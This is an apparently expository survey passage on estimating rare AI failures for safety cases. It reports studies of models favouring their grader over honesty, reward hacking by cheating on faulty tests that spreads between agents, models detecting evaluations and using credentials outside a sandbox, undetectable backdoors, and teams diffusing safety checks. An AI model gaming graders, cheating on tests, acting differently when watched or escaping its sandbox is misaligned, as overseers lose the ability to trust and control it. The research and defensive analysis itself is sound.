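This gives developers a principled place to stop, which Gao and colleagues couldn't provide. It doesn't help with rare disasters, because the model assumes a normal distribution, under which an answer ten standard deviations below average has a probability of only about $10^{-23}$.

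### What spreads along with reward

Selecting for a high score also selects for any trait that tends to accompany one. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and that 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones flatter the user. Training that keeps only the good answers raises the share of flattery from 50% to 60%, even though the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated this with 512 prompts, 16 possible answers to each and 2,000 training updates. A hidden quality that determined the reward was correlated with an irrelevant trait, and both became more common during training.

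Limiting each update to a small change doesn't stop such a trait from growing. If each update can raise an answer's probability by at most 1%, 2,000 updates can still raise it by a factor of $1.01^{2000}$, about 440 million. In the simulation, a trait that never occurred at the start could not grow. This protection is weaker in real networks, because training on one behaviour can change others.

During training, a program or model called the grader scores a model's answers. Working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well in almost every training environment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this trait by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and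 an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to favour the grader's preferences more over those of users or developers, though the trend varied in strength. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

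This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce such models, but it doesn't always. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

The variety of training may partly explain the difference between o3 and Olmo, though nobody has yet shown that it does. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit rewarded in only one of 100 environments gets about 1% as much reinforcement as one rewarded in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

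A model that follows its grader and one that does what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Tests scored by similar graders can't distinguish them either. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training therefore selects for passing detection, since undetected violations aren't penalised. It adds that even perfect detection may not prevent violations, because a model can accept the penalty when the gain is larger. For violations that developers can specify in advance and that no gain could justify, it recommends making the forbidden action unavailable. The guarantee is then about the model's environment rather than its choices, which often makes it easier to check.

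### Does capability make every deployment a worst case?

*The Alignment Trap* anticipates the objection that engineers use quicksort despite its poor worst-case performance. It argues that a misaligned system would look for edge cases, and that a more capable one would be better at finding them.

The theorems in the paper don't establish this. They assume that a safe system is one that never causes a catastrophe on any input, so they can't show that a deployment will reach the bad inputs. A calculation elsewhere in the paper treats failures as random. On that basis, a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would cause a catastrophe every 11.6 days or so on average. If the system were instead searching for its own errors, a rate measured beforehand would be a poor guide to how soon it found one.

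Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, defends worst-case analysis on different grounds. He considers it appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee that holds across open-ended conditions of use. He accepts that narrow problems may be solvable in restricted settings, so his argument does not rule out a safety case for a specified setting. He also argues that even very rare failures add up over millions of uses. That is true, but it is an average-case argument, and a developer can answer it with a low enough error rate.

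The forum post *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* tries to explain how a system could work against its safeguards without hostile intent. Safeguards depend on assumptions, and a system built to learn what is true will tend to discover which assumptions are false. For example, if developers delete a dangerous topic from the training data, a sufficiently capable learner may infer the topic from the gap.

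A system that discovers a weakness will exploit it only if something favours doing so, as the reward can during training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

Shlegeris's point that training isn't aimed at producing a harmful model still matters here, because selection favours only what scores well. How much best-of-n selection changes the probability of a harmful answer depends heavily on how well that answer scores. The table applies the factor $nu^{n-1}$ to a harmful answer that occurs once in a million samples, with $n=1{,}000$.

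| Where the reward model ranks the harmful answer | Change in its probability | Probability after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Above all others | 1,000 times as likely | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9th percentile | 368 times as likely | 1 in 2,700 |
| 99th percentile | 23 times less likely | 1 in 23 million |
| Median | about $10^{298}$ times less likely | effectively zero |

Selection makes the harmful answer more common only if that answer scores in the top 0.7%. The same amount of selection can therefore bring about the worst case or make the system much safer, depending on the harmful answer's score.

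Someone who claims that a deployment is a worst case should be able to show that harmful outputs score near the top, or that the trained model searches for them. Someone who relies on Shlegeris's point has to show that harmful outputs, including kinds nobody has thought of, score lower and that training hasn't produced a model that searches for them. The o3 results weaken the case for relying on Shlegeris's point, since late versions of o3 mostly broke their promise when they believed that the grader would reward doing so.

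A developer can collect some of this evidence before release by having a red team write harmful answers and checking their percentiles under the reward model. If many of them score in the top 1%, the developer should plan for the full factor of $n$. If they all score near the bottom, the remaining risk comes from harmful answers unlike the ones the team wrote, and from what the trained model does without reward-model selection.

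## Language models in deployment: failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer controls how strongly a reward model selects, but users choose the inputs after release. They send the most popular language models billions of queries a day, while safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries. If a model gives a disastrous answer to one query in a million, a test of 3,000 queries would miss the problem 99.7% of the time. At a billion queries a day, it would give about 1,000 disastrous answers daily.

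A model can pass every test and still fail often in deployment. By the rule of three, 3,000 test queries without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A model that handles a billion queries a day could therefore still fail up to a million times a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once a day on average, the developer would need three billion test queries without a failure, which is three days of real traffic.

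### One request, 10,000 answers

A language model samples its answers, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next, but most tests record only one answer per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to jailbreak them. They counted how many requests got a harmful answer when the model always picked the most likely next word, and how many got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

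| Model | Likeliest answer harmful | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes can change the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests even if the tested model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, but some of the rare answers it flagged may still be false alarms.

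Because 10,000 answers per request are expensive, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it more willing to comply, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of answer $x$ under the original and unsafe versions, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

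$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and every such answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each is given a weight of one thousandth, so the estimate comes out at about one in 10,000, give or take 13%. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would turn up no harmful ones 95% of the time. In the team's experiments, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It is unreliable for any kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version also rarely gives. A few hundred samples will probably contain none of these, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem.

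The same team had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make the paraphrases more effective. Paraphrasing one request raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who has measured the failure rate for one wording therefore knows little about the rate for others.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the highest risk among the remaining 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every paraphrase in the second group reworded a request in the first. The experiment shows that one can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting the risk from new requests.

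### Forecasting from the ten most dangerous queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. They start from a query's elicitation probability $p$, the share of sampled answers to that query that show the unwanted behavior. Two queries that have produced only refusals would both pass a simple pass/fail test, even though their elicitation probabilities may be one in a thousand and one in a billion.

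They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, shows that the highest of many independent draws usually follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. In that case, if $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

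$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

This line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast for the most dangerous of $n$ queries is the score at which the line gives $S=1/n$, converted back into a probability.

Two points instead of ten are enough to show how the forecast behaves. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% have probabilities above $10^{-4}$. Making the group ten times smaller multiplied the size of the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. The line implies that each further factor of ten multiplies it by two thirds again.

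| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

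The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the 28%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, because a program can compute that without sampling. A smaller experiment, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword, had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked for the probability that a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

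There are several situations in which the fit should fail:

- Ten queries are a small sample. If the top 0.1% in the example had started at one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been one in 310 instead of one in 60.
- The line always leads to near certainty if $n$ is large enough. If no query can push the probability above 1%, say because a filter stops most harmful answers, the forecast will eventually be far too high.
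- A rare failure may have a different cause from the common ones. Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time, and the phrase has no effect on how the model handles other queries. The ten highest scores from a test of 1,000 then contain no trace of it.
- The test and deployment queries must come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ, and they point out that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model's answers.

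They also tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but a deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. So the method is useful for finding out that a model is more dangerous than its test record suggests. A low forecast is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because it depends on the unobserved part of the tail having the same shape as the observed part.

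### A red team as a distribution

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the risk of failures that no tester has found. Testers usually report the harmful inputs they discovered. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs with some distribution $D$. The quantity of interest is then

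$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big],$$

where $M$ is the model and $C$ is a detector that flags catastrophic outputs. A team that has tried 10,000 inputs without success may still have a one in ten million chance of success on each new attempt, and ARC wants to compute that chance without waiting for the success.

The proposal is aimed especially at deceptive models, which behave well on inputs they classify as training or a test and pursue other goals otherwise. Such a model might misclassify a test as real use once in a billion inputs, so a red team would almost certainly never see it fail. But a harmless model would take a complicated catastrophic action only by accident, which is far less likely than one in a billion. A rough estimate of the probability of such an action would therefore be enough to tell the two models apart.

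ARC looks at the model's internals to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding a harmful input. Suppose the detector fires only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is $100^{-20}=10^{-40}$. More generally, one can describe the distribution of activations in a network's first layer, for example by their averages and correlations, and then work out how each later layer transforms it, up to the output.

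ARC itself considers this layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results match. They always will, but an estimator that can't model the function will treat them as two independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of a match. Because the method doesn't keep track of how each layer computed its values, it can miss correlations like those that made the trays of flight electronics fail together.

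Even a perfect estimator would leave other problems. If a deceptive model misbehaves only on an input that the red team can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, then $D$ assigns that input zero probability and the estimate misses the failure. The detector might also be unable to recognize some catastrophic actions, and a capable model might be able to identify them.

### How well the estimates work

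Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem small enough that they could check the estimates. They used language models with one, two or four layers and eight simple input distributions, such as random fragments of computer code. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would predict a given token (a word or piece of a word), allowing each method about 65,000 runs of the model. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

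They compared two approaches, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such inputs. Its best version splits each of the model's internal states into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

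Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives an excellent estimate of that hash's probability. They acknowledge that single-token outputs and inputs made of independent tokens are unrealistic.

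*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the task with the same kind of small model and found that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare probabilities, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Its alternative breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the internal states reach a first threshold, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on for eight thresholds, the estimate is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million.

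This was more accurate than the recombination method in two of the three models and about equal in the third, when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could score better because it tended to overestimate. A safety case should generally use an estimator that tends to overestimate, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

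Other work returns to full-sized language models and studies their possible answers to one fixed prompt. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal states to periodically shift sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why a good guide for this sampling is hard to get. The ideal guide would give the probability, at each point in an answer, that the failure will occur, but its value before the first word is the same probability the researcher is trying to estimate.

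*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) improved on ARC's earlier approach. It covers simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method tracks averages, correlations and more complicated statistics from layer to layer without running the network on any inputs. With enough computing for 5,695 samples, sampling cannot usefully estimate the probability of events rarer than about one in 5,700. With the same computing, the new method had a relative error under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat the alternatives for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer.

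These networks had random weights, so they are themselves an average case. Training selects a network's weights, and ARC had already warned that treating a trained network as random would give terrible estimates. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the structure that training produced from the remaining randomness, which would probably require a record of training. Until someone does this for a trained language model, a safety case can't rest on such an estimate.

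### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

The idea of estimating tail risk grew out of a more ambitious aim: to ensure that powerful AI systems never fail too badly, even on new kinds of input. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, argued that developers should do this because a system with good average performance on the training distribution could still fail catastrophically and quickly do irreversible damage. He thought the difficulty of preventing such failures was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing machine-learning methods might prove impossible.

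Christiano wanted worst-case guarantees mainly against malign failures, in which a system remains competent but uses its abilities for a goal nobody intended. He distinguished these from benign failures, in which a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. He assumed that an overseer smarter than the system could recognize malign failures, but admitted that the two kinds can't always be clearly separated. If a system searches for the plan that best satisfies its prediction of what people want, a small mistake in the prediction can make the search work against them.

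One of the three techniques he considered was adversarial training. He worried that each failure might be harder to find than the last. If the $N$th takes $2^N$ seconds to find, searching a million times longer reveals only about 20 more, and many that the developers missed will appear in deployment. He hoped to make the search easier, for instance by giving the adversary more information about the system.

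Verification means proving that no input causes a failure. It requires a specification, a precise statement of what counts as failure, and nobody can write one for "harmful". Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification for a faster system. Another possibility was to extend a catastrophe detector to a wider range of attacks than real inputs allow, which can make it easier to prove that none succeeds.

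Training only makes a model intelligent in ways that affect its behavior on the training data. Christiano inferred that a malign failure, which takes intelligence, must use parts of the model that are also active in training. If so, developers could find the danger through transparency, which means looking inside the model, as it processes ordinary data. He warned against training away each problem they found, since this might remove the failures people could understand and leave the ones they couldn't.

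Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with the aim but doubted that any of these techniques would provide a guarantee. Adversarial training might remove every failure, but he didn't see how developers could know that it had. He expected verification to need far more checks against the specification than training does, and he expected the gap to widen in more complex environments. He thought transparency would add safety, but that nobody could guarantee it revealed every failure in a form people understand. Christiano replied that verification might take little extra work if the property was easy to satisfy and the task was hard. He gave no comparable answer on how developers would know that adversarial training had worked.

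Later evidence mostly supports Shah on adversarial training. KataGo still lost to a newly trained opponent after nine rounds of it. Verification has advanced where a specification exists, as with small changes to an image, but researchers still have no specification for harmful text. ARC's work on tail risk partly weakens the goal from "never" to "with very low probability", and it still requires, as Christiano did, a detector that can recognize a catastrophe.

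Transparency has changed the most. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can read it, which Christiano couldn't do in 2018. Developers also learned from this reasoning that models often identify a prompt as a possible test.

### Models that recognize tests

Test results carry over to deployment only if the model treats test inputs and deployment inputs alike. A model that can tell them apart may behave well in tests and differently in deployment, and a larger test of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

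The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines new models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The usual monitor is another language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning.

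Other developers see the same trend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehavior.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. But suppose it misbehaved only when it had not considered this. If it considered the possibility on 96% of 3,000 test queries, only the other 120 would be informative. If the test found no failures, the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 2.5%, instead of 0.1%, for the failure rate on queries the model answers without thinking of a test. If the model misbehaved only when it was sure that it was not in a test, there might be no informative queries.

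This makes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39%. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. It also said that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

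The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the new model respects boundaries, that it more often suspects a test, or both. To separate these explanations, a developer could compare scenarios in which the model wrote that it suspected a test with those in which it didn't, although a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. Records of real use are better evidence because their inputs come from deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic as a warning of how close a model is to some unwanted behavior. This helps with failures that build up gradually, but the warning may come too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

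### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a deliberate change that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a company training a classifier for a customer can insert a backdoor that the customer cannot practically detect. They gave two constructions, which rely on different assumptions.

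The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature of the rest, and changes its answer if so. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot feasibly find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It does not cover a customer who inspects the program and notices the signature check.

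The second construction covers only certain simple networks, in which training leaves a layer of random weights unchanged. To plant the backdoor, the company draws these weights from a distribution subtly different from the usual one. Even a customer who has all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor. For one type of network, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. For another, it assumes that detecting a faint sparse pattern in random data is hard. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model.

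The first construction resembles the system with one failing input in a million, but its failures are far rarer. If a random input carries a valid signature with probability $2^{-128}$, finding one by sending a billion random queries a day would take about $10^{27}$ years on average. The classifier would have an excellent average-case guarantee against everyone except the holder of the key, who can trigger the backdoor with one query. A forecast from the ten most dangerous test queries would also miss the backdoor.

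### When defence is possible

A defender may be able to cope with a backdoor without finding it in advance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied a game in which the defender only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives. The trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary input distribution. The attacker then changes the model's answer on that input and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all others. The defender receives the model and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

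With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed by training a replacement model if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension of the class of possible models. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million. The defender labels 100,000 random inputs with the suspect model, and there is at most a 1% chance that the backdoor affects any of those labels. With that many examples, the best learning methods have an error rate of about 1%. The replacement will therefore give the original answer on the trigger about 98% of the time, and its disagreement with the suspect model exposes the backdoor.

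This depends on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose it might pick an input on which any replacement would also err. A computationally efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But under standard assumptions about obfuscation (scrambling programs so that nobody can work out how they function), none exists for the class of all reasonably small programs.

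If a buyer had to retrain a language model from scratch to check it, there would be no point in buying one. For this reason, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes the problem of finding a natural class of models that defenders can protect efficiently but nobody can learn efficiently.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2025) shows how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. The method relies on structure in the correct answers, not in the model. Suppose the correct answer is whether an odd number of certain bits in the input are 1, and the model is right on 99% of random inputs. To answer a suspicious input $x$, the defender draws a random bit string $r$ and forms $x\oplus r$ by flipping the bits of $x$ wherever $r$ has a 1. The correct answer for $x$ is "odd" exactly when the correct answers for $r$ and $x\oplus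 r$ differ.

Each of these two strings is uniformly random on its own, whatever $x$ is, so the model gets both right at least 98% of the time. Taking a majority vote over 21 independent draws brings the chance of a wrong answer below one in a trillion for every $x$, including the trigger. The defender has turned an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one by choosing the model's inputs at random. The proofs cover answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials and certain other mathematical forms. Nobody has found a comparable rule for the questions people ask language models, where the answer to one question can't generally be worked out from the answers to two random ones.

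## Teams of AI agents: when failures are not independent

Forecasts of rare failures treat a model's answers as independent draws, and a developer who runs many agents in parallel might treat the agents the same way. Suppose a coding agent cheats on 2% of its tasks, and 256 copies of it work on a project. If they act independently, the expected number of cheaters is $256\times0.02\approx5$, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The chance of 20 or more is about one in three million, so the developer might claim in a safety case that reviewers who can deal with 20 cheaters will almost never face more than they can handle.

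The expected number depends on one assumption, that a rate measured on agents working alone still applies when they work together. The narrow spread around it also depends on independence. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' cheating, the variance of the number of cheaters among $n$ agents with cheating rate $p$ is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

The average number of cheaters is about five whatever the correlation between agents, but a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to 11.5. With a correlation of 1, there is a 2% chance that all 256 agents cheat, and otherwise none do. The claim also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that a single cheater can't do serious damage.

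### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether they copy each other's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had cheated. Before each experiment, Vaid committed to a sample size, an analysis and a range of predicted results.

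Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which a program usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The table shows the main comparisons for this model.

| Agents who cheated | Comparison group |
|---|---|
| 94% with an accepted cheat in the team's record | 4% with only honest work in the record |
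| 96% with one accepted cheat that Vaid had planted | 44% with no cheat planted |
| 96% when the record labelled the cheat as accepted | 68% when it added that an audit had reversed the acceptance |
| 70% on a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 32% on a new problem, after an empty record on the earlier one |
| 44% with a cheating neighbour in a network | 2% with no cheating neighbour |

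The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Those teams produced their own records, so which agents saw a cheat was not random, and teams with only honest work may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. The second row is better evidence because Vaid controlled the records. In that row, one accepted cheat raised the rate by about 50 percentage points.

The 44% in that row is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 who hadn't read it. A developer who adds such a sentence to the instructions for 256 agents changes all their cheating rates at once, before any agent has copied another.

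Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. The reviewer's near-perfect score measured only how many cheats it let through, so it did not reflect the cheating that spread through the record of rejected ones.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its cheating rate on such tasks is probably below 3.6%. But the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

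### From neighbour to neighbour

The last row of the table comes from 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code its six neighbours had written in the previous round, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, leaving the other 191 free to choose.

On one problem, in the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. The 30% is about 57 agents per network, whereas the calculation with a 2% rate would predict four. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater in any round.

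Copying can't explain all of this, because in the first of those rounds about 21 agents per network cheated, although the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none who saw an empty record. This suggests that the agents were reacting to a shared circumstance as well as to each other. The contrast between 44% and 2% may therefore reflect both effects, since Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours at random.

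How far cheating spreads depends on how many others each cheater influences. If each one leads $R$ others to cheat on average, and $R$ is below 1, five initial cheaters become about $5/(1-R)$ in total, or 10 for $R=0.5$ and 50 for $R=0.9$. If $R$ is above 1, cheating can keep growing until few agents are left to influence. Hu and colleagues analyse when reward hacking that spreads this way grows, persists or dies out. In their experiments, agents based on small open models passed reward hacking on to stronger closed ones. The system also tended to send more tasks to agents that cheated, which favoured cheating even when no agent copied another.

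Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating if they came early. In Vaid's networks, early warnings held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

These tasks were harsher than most real work, because no honest agent could pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Real software projects contain faulty tests, but nobody has measured how often a team of deployed agents encounters a faulty test and then sees a teammate's cheat accepted. The experiments are strong evidence against assuming that agents fail independently, but they give little basis for choosing a number to use instead.

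### A check that belongs to nobody

Agents can also fail together because each leaves the same job to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but no program could do both.

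The teams' programs missed more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, while with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a single agent's results nor a team's results on another task would have predicted how a team behaved. However, the comparison assumes that the single agent's balance between safety and cost is the right one.

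Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. But the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

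A safety case can count nine agents as nine separate chances to catch a fault only if their failures are independent. If each agent independently had an even chance of testing the complete program, all nine would fail to test it in an average of one in 512 runs. That calculation doesn't apply when an agent skips the test because the other eight are present.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification written by the manager with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Even this closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other developers would need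 to repeat the comparison.

### The July 2026 incident

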